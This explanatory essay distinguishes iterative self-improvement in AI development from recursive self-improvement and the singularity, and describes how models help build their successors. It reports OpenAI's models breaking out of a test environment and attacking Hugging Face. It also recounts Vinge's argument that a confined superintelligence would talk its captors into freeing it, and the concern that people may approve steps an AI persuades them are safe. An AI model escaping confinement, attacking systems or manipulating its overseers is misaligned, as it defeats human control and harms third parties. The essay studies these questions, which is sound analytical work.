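# Iterative self-improvement in AI development, and how it differs from the singularity

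## What the label means and how it is used

Iterative self-improvement is an informal name for a loop in AI development in which an AI system helps people build the next system, which then helps them build the one after it. People who use the name this way claim only that the loop repeats, not that each round brings a larger or faster gain than the last or that people will stop taking part in the work.

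In a typical round, a company's engineers use a working model, N, to help build its successor, N+1. N writes some of the training software, finds bugs in it, runs small experiments and produces example data. People choose which experiments are worth running, check the results and decide when to start the long and expensive training run that produces N+1. If N+1 programs better than N did, the engineers begin work on N+2 with a better assistant. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, says in the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) that developers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. The models' share of the work has since grown. According to Business Standard's *Self-improving AI systems are emerging, but not in the way people expected*, Anthropic, which makes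 the Claude models, reports that its own AI now writes more than 80 per cent of the code the company merges into its codebase.

The whole cycle is called the development loop. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats it as a research-and-development system made up of the models that researchers use and all the processes that generate, evaluate, train and deploy successors. In the paper's simplest version of the loop, today's AI capability changes how productive the next stretch of research is. Only a fraction of that gain survives the development pipeline. For example, a faster programmer is little help while everybody waits for a training run to finish. The surviving part appears after a delay, as capability in a successor that has passed its tests. Knowing that the loop repeats is not enough to work out the size of the gain, the loss or the delay.

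The word "self" also needs some care. When engineers train model N+1, model N does not change; a different system replaces it. *From AGI to ASI*, a 2026 report on how AI might pass from human-level to far superhuman ability, explains in a footnote that it uses "self" in a purely structural sense, for a process that refers back to itself, and that "auto-improvement" would be an equally good name.

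Four older terms come up constantly around this loop, and each carries more than the idea of repetition.

*Recursive self-improvement*, or RSI, is the closest of these terms and by far the most common. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces its classic sense to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who used it in the 2000s for improvement that expands a system's capacity to improve as well as making it better at its tasks. Other people keep the term for a loop that runs without humans. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quotes Anthropic's version, in which each new Claude could come from the previous one with no human involvement.

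An *intelligence explosion* is I. J. Good's 1965 idea that machines designing better machines would quickly leave human intelligence far behind. The *singularity*, in Vernor Vinge's sense, is the point after the creation of superhuman intelligence when older models of the future stop working. In growth economics, the word literally means that a quantity reaches infinity in finite time. *Takeoff* is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, and people disagree about whether it will be slow or fast. In 2018, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a well-known test, by which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year, and fast otherwise.

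A plainer name for the development loop is useful mainly because a person can accept that the loop is running today and still reject every prediction attached to these four terms.

### An informal phrase

The plainer name, however, is not well established. In June 2026 the economist Tom Cunningham collected definitions from more than two dozen publications, starting with Good, and charted which publication coined each term and which later ones adopted it. His *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) does not list "iterative self-improvement". This is only limited evidence against the phrase, because no later publication adopted most of the terms he lists. He finds that only a handful became shared vocabulary: "intelligence explosion", "singularity", "recursive self-improvement", "explosive growth", and a recent cluster of terms around the "software intelligence explosion",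 in which AI improves rapidly through software alone.

Technical catalogues also omit the phrase "iterative self-improvement". In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and complained that the field's vocabulary had multiplied faster than its concepts. They list self-refine, self-correct, self-reward, self-play, self-distill, self-train, self-evolve and self-verify, but not "iterative self-improvement". In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster (2025), two researchers at Meta, tabulate seven interpretations of "self-improvement" in AI research. Their table begins with ordinary model training and ends with metaphorical or rhetorical usage, with no row for the iterative kind. Named authors who adopt the phrase as a defined label are hard to find, and it appears instead in forum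 comments and loose descriptions.

The idea behind the label is easier to find under another name, recursive self-improvement (RSI). Toby Ord, a philosopher who works on risks from AI, observes in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Good's argument depends on a step that designers can repeat, in which one AI creates a second, which creates a third. He calls this process RSI and uses the term "very inclusively", so that it covers cases where humans still do almost all of the work. RSI in this sense is roughly the same as iterative self-improvement. In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, Ken Huang, writing as kenhuangus, also favors keeping the term without implying an intelligence explosion. He treats RSI as an engineering claim about a feedback loop, which may be weak, partial and heavily supervised.

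This solution doesn't stop other people from using RSI to mean something else. Among the definitions in Cunningham's survey, Nick Bostrom's from 2014 describes an AI that designs an improved version of itself, a process he says might continue long enough to cause an intelligence explosion. Tom Davidson and colleagues, writing in 2026, describe RSI as creating a feedback loop that leads to one. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic, also in 2026, apply the term to an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and add that "we are not there yet". OpenAI, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*, sees early signs of RSI in today's systems. These last two statements may reflect different definitions rather than a disagreement about how far AI has come. The Los Angeles Times reported that some companies count any feedback from AI into model improvement as RSI, while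 others reserve the term for full autonomy.

In October 2026, the computer scientist and game theorist Vincent Conitzer joined a working group of specialists at an event run by the safety nonprofit FAR.AI. The group's job was to list the conditions under which it would make sense to proceed with RSI. The long list included fixing cybersecurity holes, understanding how to align advanced AI with what is good for humanity, and making sure that the resulting AI would not fill the universe with space probes. The group soon realised that it had to settle what RSI was. One question is whether a process counts if humans are still needed for some steps but everything moves much faster. Conitzer (2026) remarks in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that this already seems true. Another is whether it counts if the AI does everything except supply its own hardware and approve its own proposals. In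 that case, people may go on approving steps that they no longer understand, because the AI argues that the steps are safe.

Conitzer thought the participants disagreed more deeply about what would happen once the process took off than about definitions, with some picturing a stronger version of current AI and others something beyond human understanding. Clearer definitions would have saved the group some time but would not have settled this disagreement.

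### Three things the phrase can mean

Some people in online discussions contrast "iterative" with "recursive" self-improvement. They use "iterative" for a process that repeats while its ability to improve stays fixed, and they expect roughly linear progress from it. The reference page on recursive self-improvement at LessWrong, a forum with a long history of debate about AI risk, makes the same distinction without using the word "iterative". It says that an agent that merely improves itself gets a linear succession of improvements, while one that also improves its ability to improve gets exponentially more from each step.

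The difference between constant and compounding gains is small at first but becomes large over many rounds. Suppose capability starts at 100. If every round adds the same amount g, capability after n rounds is 100 + gn. If every round adds a fixed fraction k of the capability already reached, it is 100(1 + k)ⁿ. With g = 10 and k = 10 per cent, both give 110 after the first round. After ten rounds the totals are 200 and about 259, a difference that a noisy benchmark might not detect. After fifty they are 600 and about 11,700.

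Repeated improvement by a fixed method is an established technique. Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, says in Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* that evolutionary computation and reinforcement learning have refined systems through feedback for decades. In a simple evolutionary program, for instance, the computer repeatedly makes random changes to a candidate design and keeps those that score better. The procedure for changing the designs stays the same as they improve.

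The step from "improves its ability to improve" to "exponential" is less certain than the LessWrong page suggests. It holds if each gain in capability produces a proportionate gain in the next round, but fails if the remaining problems get harder at the same pace. The argument also depends on where one draws the boundary of the system that improves. The page cites human history as self-improvement that was not recursive, since people passed on knowledge and infrastructure but kept the same brains. Yet David Roodman's model of economic history, which Cunningham quotes, uses a superexponential equation for world output, meaning that the growth rate itself rises. If Roodman's equation is anywhere near right, a species with fixed brains made much faster than linear progress, presumably because its tools and institutions for making discoveries improved. The same could hold for a laboratory whose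 current model has fixed weights.

A machine-learning researcher may instead take the phrase to mean repeated self-training. A model attempts a large batch of mathematics problems, a checker picks out the correct solutions, the model trains on those, and the cycle repeats. Chen and colleagues classify such methods as "training-time self-iteration", in which a system generates data, rewards or teaching signals that update its own weights, and they place 340 of their 1,250 papers in this category. In the terms of Weston and Foerster's table, basic self-training changes a model's weights and training data but leaves the objective, architecture and code as people wrote them. Chen and colleagues call improvement against a fixed external evaluator "bounded self-refinement" and distinguish it from open-ended RSI, in which a system also changes the criteria or mechanisms of improvement.

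*Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a paper on skills for robots and other embodied agents, notes that software-agent researchers now apply "recursive self-improvement" to loops that rewrite the prompts, tools and memory around a model whose weights stay frozen. Calling a loop "recursive" therefore does not necessarily mean that anything like Good's process is under way. In *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) distinguish changes by whether they persist. An agent may revise an answer and forget the revision when the episode ends, or it may carry an update into later work. They speak of recursive development only where the system modifies the procedures that produce, judge or admit future updates.

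The broad sense, as in the example of models N and N+1, concerns a lineage of systems and the organisation that builds them. Chen and colleagues make a similar distinction when they say of AI systems doing AI research that improvement compounds "across systems, not within one". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a 2026 analysis of ways AI could cause a catastrophe, describes an arrangement of AI agents, humans, automated evaluators and computers, and states that recursive improvement need not involve one AI rewriting itself. The analysis also requires that what one cycle produces add to the capacity for further improvement, which growing AI participation alone does not demonstrate. Iterative self-improvement in the broad sense covers both laboratories where this condition holds and those where nobody has yet shown that it does.

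The label "iterative self-improvement" can mislead because it has a broad and a narrow sense. Suppose model N+1 writes better training code than model N did, so engineers finish N+2 sooner. The ability to improve has then increased. People who contrast "iterative" with "recursive" would call this recursive and exclude it from the label, but the broad sense includes it. A reader who assumes the narrow sense will therefore mistake a neutral description of what laboratories do for a forecast of steady, linear progress.

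Other readers will read too much into "self-improvement", which suggests a machine that works alone and gets better every time. The broad sense of the term implies neither. In a small test by Conitzer, an AI built another AI with almost no human help but did not advance the state of the art. As an ordinary user, he asked an AI system to train as large a language model as it could in its environment. From that single prompt, which gave no real detail on how to proceed, the system trained a small model from scratch. When he asked for improvements, it tried several, apparently with some success. The resulting model was still far less capable than the system that made it, which is unsurprising given how little computing power was available.

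### The nearest rivals

In his newsletter, *Import AI 460*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) distinguishes two versions of RSI. The "maximalist" version is an AI system smart enough to design its own successor autonomously, and he puts the chance of it by the end of 2028 at 60 per cent. The "prosaic" version is "a compounding speedup of the productivity of the AI labs themselves", which he thinks has started at Anthropic. The word "compounding" makes prosaic RSI a stronger claim than iterative self-improvement. Clark's main evidence is that Anthropic merged eight times as much code in 2026 as in the years 2021 to 2024. That is a large jump in output, and growth was faster in 2026 than before, but it doesn't show whether the gains feed further gains. Clark himself says the evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. Nathan Lambert's *Lossy self-improvement* leans the other way, proposing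 that models are at the core of the loop but that friction undoes the assumptions behind RSI.

The distinction between "easy" and "hard" recursive self-improvement (RSI) comes from a forum thread, *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?*. In easy RSI, AI becomes good enough at research to replace human researchers and develop other, better AI. In hard RSI, a system changes its own design and keeps the same memories and goals. The thread's opening post gives a deliberately unrealistic example, a language model that swaps out whole components of its own network without damaging itself. When one participant asked how a new version of oneself differs from a successor, the reply was that GPT-5 training GPT-6 would be easy RSI, and GPT-5 turning into something else without losing any stored information would be hard RSI. The opening post also argues that a system that builds a successor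 might build a misaligned one, and that a system that only modifies itself avoids this danger if its goals survive the change, which the argument assumes.

The word "easy" can mislead. It describes the engineering route, which the post calls a straightforward extension of what laboratories already do. But easy RSI no longer involves human researchers, so it is much closer to Clark's maximalist version than to his prosaic one.

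Weston and Foerster recommend what they call co-improvement, in which people build the first system and then do research with it, so that the AI and the researchers both get better at the work. They claim that this would be safer and faster than trying to remove humans from the research process. They argue that it would be faster because humans and AI currently excel at different things, and because past breakthroughs took researchers a lot of effort and many dead ends, which a capable collaborator could reduce. They respond to the objection that laboratories already work this way by arguing that the help AI gives today is mostly a by-product of general capability, and that skills improve further when developers target them, as happened with coding.

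The safety half of the argument seems stronger to me. Weston and Foerster expect AI to outpace people in more and more respects, which would make it harder to defend the claim that human partners speed things up. They don't measure that advantage in the meantime.

| Label | Who does the improving | Do people stay? | Speed implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative self-improvement (broad sense) | AI systems and the people who build them | Yes today; left open for later | None |
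| Prosaic RSI (Clark) | A laboratory using its own models | Yes | Compounding gains in productivity |
| Maximalist RSI (Clark) | An AI system that designs its successor | Not for the design work | None in the definition |
| Easy RSI (*What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?*) | AI researchers, building other AI | Not as researchers | None in the definition |
| Hard RSI (same thread) | One AI, changing its own design | No role given | None in the definition |
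| Co-improvement (Weston and Foerster) | People and AI, each improving the other | Yes, by design | Faster than full autonomy, on the authors' account |

Several of these pairs mark the ends of a range. One reply in the easy-and-hard thread gave the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which by some accounts writes most of its own code. The tool speeds up its own development even though the loop is incomplete, which raises the question of how far out of the loop humans must be before the label fully applies. The labels don't specify this, so writers need to add the detail themselves. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* asks authors to specify how much human involvement remains and where. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* gives similar detail about its own loop. It says that only the material around the model changes, disclaims the highest of five proposed levels of RSI, and calls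 a gain self-improvement only where a control provides a baseline for it.

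## Vinge's singularity and the separate claims inside it

The modern idea of the singularity comes largely from a short paper that Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, predicted that within thirty years, or by 2023, people would have the technology to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. AI enthusiasts had been making similar promises for three decades, so he also gave specific dates, writing that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

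Vinge thought AI was only one of several possible routes to the singularity. A computer might become superhumanly intelligent, but so might a large computer network together with its users, a person working through a very close computer interface, or a person whose brain biologists had improved. He called the work on networks and interfaces "intelligence amplification" and thought it very likely an easier route than pure AI, because it builds on human minds that already work. He suggested, for example, letting teams of a human and a computer enter chess tournaments. He also thought the internet, as a joint human and machine tool, might bring on the singularity before anything else did. A laboratory in which engineers and a model build the next model together resembles intelligence amplification at least as much as it resembles a machine improving itself, so Vinge's account can apply even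 when people remain involved in development.

Vinge expected runaway change because he thought intelligence drives progress. Entities more intelligent than people should speed progress up, and he saw no reason why that progress would not include creating still more intelligent entities, even faster. He thought the best analogy was evolution. Natural selection tests a design by letting animals live or die, whereas people can run "what if" experiments in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that ran such simulations much faster than we do would open a similar gap between itself and us.

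The analogy makes one large speed-up believable, but it gives less support to the idea that the speed-up repeats. Vinge offers little argument for repetition except that he sees no reason against it. He is also vague about the pace. He mentions change in the blink of an eye, and a novel in which it takes hours, but says that developments once expected in a million years will probably arrive within the next century.

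Vinge thought prediction would fail more because the new minds would be strange than because they would be fast. He distinguished "weak superhumanity", a mind like ours that runs faster, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a different quality. A dog's mind running at very high speed for a thousand years might never reach a human insight, and he thought the best guesses about the world after the singularity should start from minds that exceed ours roughly as ours exceed those of dogs. He believed science-fiction writers had noticed the problem first, because their job was to write specific stories about the future and they kept reaching a point beyond which they couldn't picture it.

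This argument shows only that people could not foresee what such a mind would think of. They might still foresee some things about the world it lived in, and Vinge himself goes on to predict several, including very high-bandwidth networks between minds and plenty of jobs left for machines of only human ability.

### Good's argument and the step it left out

Vinge credits the idea of the runaway to I. J. Good, a British statistician, and quotes the central passage of Good's 1965 article. The argument is short:

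1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and machines would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought somebody would more likely than not build one in the twentieth century, but nobody did.

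The definition and the second step are hard to dispute. The third step is less clear, because Good doesn't say what the new machines are better than. A machine that designs better than any person can certainly design better machines than people could. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, a better designer ought to be able to improve on it, so one round of improvement follows fairly naturally.

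An intelligence explosion needs many rounds of improvement and gains that don't dwindle. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10 per cent more capable, the successor designs one that is 5 per cent more capable than itself, and every later gain is half the one before. Each machine designs a better one, as Good's third step requires, but none is ever more than about 21 per cent more capable than the first.

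The philosopher David Chalmers supplied the missing premise in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). His proportionality thesis is that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If people, at level 1, can design a machine at level 1 + k, that machine can design one at (1 + k)², and capability compounds with each new machine.

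Chalmers discussed diminishing returns as one way the thesis could fail, and he qualified his conclusions with the phrase "absent defeaters", which covers things such as a disaster or a decision to stop. He also saw that the argument doesn't need a general notion of intelligence. It works for any capacity if having more of it makes a system proportionately better at creating systems that have it, as long as the other abilities people care about rise with it. This version is easier to apply to real systems, since skill at AI research is an obvious candidate and researchers can at least try to measure it. But whether the thesis is true depends on how quickly research problems get harder as the easier ones run out, which no definition of an ultraintelligent machine will settle.

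Good began with a machine that already surpassed every human, whereas Eliezer Yudkowsky's "seed AI" can start well below human ability. It is a program that people design to understand and rewrite itself, so that it can do most of the improvement on its own. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, credit texts he wrote in 2001 and 2007 with codifying recursive self-improvement within this framework. They describe a causal chain in which recursive self-improvement is the mechanism, the intelligence explosion is the process and the singularity is the hypothesised end state. Recursive self-improvement does not guarantee an intelligence explosion or a singularity.

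The seed AI also differs from the development loop in that it is one program that edits itself, whereas the loop replaces each model with a new one. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, surveyed the types of self-improving software and the limits that computation places on them. As Zhang and colleagues summarise his scheme, the lowest level is a program that alters its code without necessarily getting better, such as a virus that disguises itself. Weak recursive self-improvement raises performance within a fixed framework and runs into diminishing returns. Strong recursive self-improvement raises the ability to improve. They judge that no deployed system has convincingly reached the strong level, though this judgement applies to individual systems and not to whole laboratories.

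Machines that build machines need not build better ones, according to an older idea of John von Neumann's that Zhang and colleagues take as their starting point. In the late 1940s, von Neumann began to study automata that construct other automata. He believed there was a critical level of complexity. Automata below it make simpler ones, so the line degenerates, while automata above it, with the right arrangement, can make more complex ones, and the process can become explosive. He never defined this measure of complexity precisely, so nobody can use it to say whether a modern laboratory is above the critical level.

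### Six claims that can be true separately

This story contains at least six claims, though people tend to accept or reject them all together. The people who told it did not all make the same claims.

| Claim | Good | Vinge | Iterative self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines contribute to their own design | Yes | Yes, on the AI route | Yes |
| They come to do so without people | Yes, implied | Possible, but human-machine teams might get there first | Not asserted |
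| Each gain makes the next one easier | Assumed, not argued | Yes, "on a still-shorter time scale" | Not asserted |
| The process is fast | "Explosion", with no timescale | Yes, from hours to a century | Not asserted |
| The outcome is unpredictable | Not in the core passage | Yes | Not asserted |
| Human dominance ends | In intelligence, yes; control depends on a docile machine | Yes | Not asserted |

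Iterative self-improvement asserts only the claim in the top row. The other five claims need premises of their own.

The claim that people will leave the process is separate from the claim that gains will grow. Models could do a growing share of the work for decades without ever running the process alone, perhaps because governments insist on human approval or because choosing which experiments to run proves hard to automate. Full automation would not guarantee growing gains either, because a laboratory that runs day and night without human staff could still face problems that get harder faster than it improves. Gains could also compound while people stay in charge, which is roughly what Jack Clark means by prosaic RSI.

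Compounding describes how each gain compares with the last, but the speed of the process also depends on how long each round takes. At 10 per cent per round, capability doubles in a little over seven rounds, which is about seven months if a round takes a month and about seven years if it takes a year. Chalmers similarly observed that an intelligence explosion and a speed explosion are logically independent. According to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), a rapid intelligence explosion in the labs could take far longer to transform daily life, since companies must redesign their workflows and workers must decide when to trust systems that keep changing.

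Fast change can also be predictable. Vinge based his thirty-year forecast on the very rapid progress in computer hardware, which he called amazingly steady. If his argument about strong superhumanity is right, a slow transition to minds we cannot understand would make the future just as hard to predict as a fast one would.

The end of human dominance is the claim people care about most, and it depends less on recursive self-improvement than it seems to. *Levels of AI Self-Improvement* argues that AI might reach a "mild superintelligence", with the combined intelligence of all humanity, even without recursive self-improvement. If so, people could lose their dominant position without an intelligence explosion. They might also keep that position after one, if they could control the machines. Good allowed for this when he wrote of a docile machine, and the engineer Eric Drexler argued that people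 could confine superhuman systems and use their results safely. Vinge thought confinement impractical. He asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly, and expected that the prisoner would sooner or later talk them into a "helpful" step that set him free. His argument applies to any sufficiently capable AI, whether or not it became capable by improving itself.

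The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi rejects the story at an earlier point. Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, quotes her objection that nobody can say what operations a machine would have to carry out to build machines smarter than people, because people don't know how to build such machines either. She concludes that forecasts of such machines by 2030 have no basis. Häggström replies that by this standard nobody could have forecast any real invention. He cites Nassim Nicholas Taleb's remark that a Stone Age forecaster who could prophesy the wheel would already know how to build one. His reply seems right about the general form of the argument. Engineers have also trained programs that beat every human at chess without being able to list the operations that make a winning move. Her objection is stronger against confident dates, since not knowing the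 method is a good reason to give a wide range.

Separating the claims also affects how probable the whole story looks. If someone gives each of the five further claims an 80 per cent chance, assuming that the ones above it in the table are true, the full story comes out at about 33 per cent. This is a reason to doubt the full story more than its parts, but not a good reason to be less worried, because several of the things people fear need only one or two of the claims.

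### The case for keeping them together

Good and Vinge would probably have said that today's development loop is what the early stage looks like. Vinge listed "symptoms" to expect on the way to the singularity: automation would take over higher and higher level jobs, new ideas would spread faster, and the notion of the singularity itself would become commonplace. He also wrote that intelligence amplification was proceeding very naturally, and that in most cases its developers did not recognise it as such. On this view, an engineer who describes the work as "just iteration" is also failing to recognise it.

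Vinge's account of how the singularity might fail to happen adds to the case. If the brain had far more computing power than most people assumed, or if the philosophical arguments against machine intelligence were correct, he expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s, because people would be unable to automate the design work that further progress needed. Machines would be powerful but would never have "woke up", and what might look like a golden age would also be an end of progress. He therefore saw automated design as one of the things that separated a world with a singularity from one without. A laboratory whose models write most of its code is some evidence about which of these worlds we live in.

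The first and second claims are also causally linked. Vinge held that every advance in automation brings such a large competitive advantage that laws against it only ensure that somebody else gets there first. If he is right, companies that use models for part of the work will keep handing more of it to them, even if nobody intends to remove people altogether.

Finally, the term "iterative self-improvement" would accurately describe both the first few rounds of an intelligence explosion and a process about to stall, so using it doesn't rule out either outcome.

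These points show that the claims bear on one another as evidence, but the claims are still separable. Every path to a runaway through AI research includes a stage where models help build models, so seeing that stage should somewhat raise one's estimate of a runaway. The increase should be smaller if the same stage would often appear in worlds where the gains fade. It probably would appear quite often, because cheap help with programming is useful to a laboratory in either case. Evidence about whether each gain makes the next one easier would be far more useful than further evidence that models help build models.

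Some sceptics also treat the claims as one. Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, calls the AI companies' talk of models programming better versions of themselves a "warmed-over version" of a trope that futurists have been peddling since the 1960s. He argues that nobody knows how to build superintelligent machines and that scaling up language models won't be nearly enough. This is an objection to where the companies say the process leads, not to the narrower claim that their models already do some of the work of building the next ones. The narrower claim is easy to check and the prediction is not, which is a reason to judge them separately.

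### "We are now, like, in the singularity"

On the *Relentless* podcast in July 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said, "We are now, like, in the singularity," and added, "This is the moment" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*, in The Indian Express, adds that he and his colleagues had discussed the idea over lunch ten years earlier "in a very not serious way". He also said that AI had been advancing exponentially, with no single moment that anybody could call the tipping point.

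When a reporter asked Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, whether he thought we had reached the singularity, he answered "No, and nor does Altman", and pointed out that Altman's forecasts put the necessary capabilities years away. TechCentral's *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun* (2026) credits the interview to Forbes, while Kyunghyang Shinmun, a South Korean newspaper, and Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*, credit it to Business Insider.

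Altman's earlier writing supports Russell's reading. In his June 2025 blog post "The Gentle Singularity", quoted by Fortune (2025), he wrote that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". But the post described only a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", which, as Shivam notes, Altman distinguished from an AI system updating its own code completely autonomously. By Good's or Vinge's standard, a larval version is a precursor of the event. Altman used "singularity" to mean a gradual transformation that begins while people are still in control and daily life feels normal. Quiroz-Gutierrez contrasts this with the version of Ray Kurzweil, the futurist who popularised the term in 2005, which involves an unmistakable break and progress that becomes impossible to predict.

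Altman and Russell could therefore agree about every fact and still give opposite answers. By 2012, some defenders of Good's argument were already distancing themselves from the word "singularity" because it had become attached to several ideas they did not want to defend. Von Neumann, whose remark to a colleague in the 1950s is the earliest use Vinge cites, seems to have meant ordinary technological progress that keeps accelerating. Vinge explicitly disagreed, writing that for him superhuman intelligence was the essence of the singularity. Altman's usage is in some ways closer to von Neumann's than to Vinge's.

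The podcast's timing added to the confusion, because a few days earlier OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that an AI escaping human control would be only part of a singularity. The AI would also have to set its own goals and sustain itself, and OpenAI's models had been pursuing a task that people gave them. Steven Boykey Sidley, a South African technology writer and investor, took the incident as confirmation. He told TechCentral that Claude would design and write the next Claude, with human oversight "only at the edges", and that this already was the singularity. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist at the University of the Witwatersrand, also used rapid self-improvement as the test but denied that AI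 had met it.

The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who saw the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement but pointed out that current systems cannot keep learning, so using one is like working with a brilliant recruit who is always on their first day. He also compared the singularity to the horizon of a black hole, which a falling traveller can cross without noticing. The scientist Gary Marcus complained that none of the chief executives had defined the term, and he rejected the idea that technology had escaped human control, since people could still shut the systems off. Separating the claims shows that the two views are compatible, because Bostrom's remark about first stirrings concerns the mechanism and Marcus's objection concerns control.

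News reports defined the singularity in several different ways within days. The Jerusalem Post's *Sam Altman claims AI singularity reached, Technion expert says it is possible* defined it as the moment when AI becomes better than humans at generating results, which requires no self-improvement. ABC's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (Zahn, 2026) described it as the point where AI becomes able to improve itself, which sets off fast progress that people may struggle to control. The first half of ABC's definition nearly describes the development loop. A reader who learned the word from that report, and then heard that Claude writes most of the code at Anthropic, could reasonably conclude that the singularity had happened without having seen evidence for the other five claims.

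## How AI systems help build their successors

The claim that machines contribute to their own design is the easiest part of the singularity story to check. In 2026 the companies that build the most capable models, often called frontier laboratories, began to publish detailed figures on it, but the figures are hard to interpret without knowing what the work involves. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists over sixty tasks that go into research at such a company, grouped into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing experiments, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing the results, and communicating them. Models help far more in some phases than in others.

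### One development cycle

Suppose a team wants its next model to finish long programming jobs that the current model abandons halfway. People still decide first which question to study, such as whether practice on longer problems would help, and whether it deserves computing time. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), people set the company's research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. High-level planning is only a minimal fraction of the output of its coding agents, models that use tools and work through many steps on their own.

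Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test of research judgement. Staff found 129 moments in real sessions where a researcher had taken a detour, showed various Claude models only the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared the answers. It rated the suggestion from Mythos Preview, the best model in April 2026, above the researcher's own choice 64 per cent of the time. But at 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20 per cent of the time. If both rates held for one model, and there were no ties, its suggestions would win more than half the time only if researchers took detours in more than two-thirds of their decisions, and few go wrong that often.

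Next, the team needs code. An engineer describes the experiment, and the model writes the program, runs it and fixes what breaks. This help matters because writing code used to take so much time. In *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, eight researchers told Epoch AI that coming up with hypotheses was fast and implementing them was slow, though both were crucial. At Anthropic, people now supply the goal of an engineering task but no longer need to supply the method. An automated Claude reviewer also reads each proposed change before it enters the shared codebase. Engineers still direct and review the work. Good code stays useful for many cycles, so a better testing tool that model N writes this month can help build N+1, N+2 and N+3.

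The team then tries its idea on small models, where a failed experiment wastes little computing. Agents can now run some of these projects from start to finish. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined working time and roughly $18,000 of computing. If the two researchers worked ordinary hours, the agents put in about ten times as much labour. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic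 sells, and a technique that works only on small models adds little to the next large one.

If the small experiments succeed, the team needs training data, in this case long programming problems with a way to tell whether a solution works. A model can write candidate problems, attempt them many times, and help discard the bad examples. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes the most important recent version of this step, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A program checks the model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind of text that led to correct ones. People choose which skills to train and what the checker should count as success. Training data is the most direct link between generations, because what model N writes can shape the internal settings, or weights, of N+1, and a mistake in the checker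 can affect them in the same way.

The main training run comes next and can occupy a huge number of chips for weeks or months. Agents watch for faults and help repair them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (2026) quotes OpenAI's account of GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released in February 2026. The research team used Codex to monitor and debug that model's training run, track patterns and propose fixes. Early versions also helped staff improve the training of later ones, so some of the feedback happened within a single generation. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer handed the problem to Claude. In about two hours, Claude traced the crashes to an obscure debugging setting and confirmed a fix, which would normally have taken a person two or three days. Faster repairs mean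 the successor is finished sooner, though they don't necessarily make it more capable.

People and models then evaluate the new system together. Models can grade thousands of answers, compare versions and look for strange behaviour, while people decide which results to trust. People also remain responsible for overseeing the agents that do all this work, but they read very little of the agents' activity. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an offline monitoring system at Anthropic flags roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the highest-priority cases reach a human.

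Finally, the developer decides whether to release the model, train it further or stop. People still make this decision at OpenAI, and in the summer of 2026 they stopped some of the work. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release after its agents attacked Hugging Face. In August it placed further restrictions on Astra, a model with possibly critical hacking abilities. In the following week, computing for Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent in the training workloads that OpenAI analysed, but other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed capacity. Stopping work on one successor can therefore leave overall development continuing at nearly the same pace.

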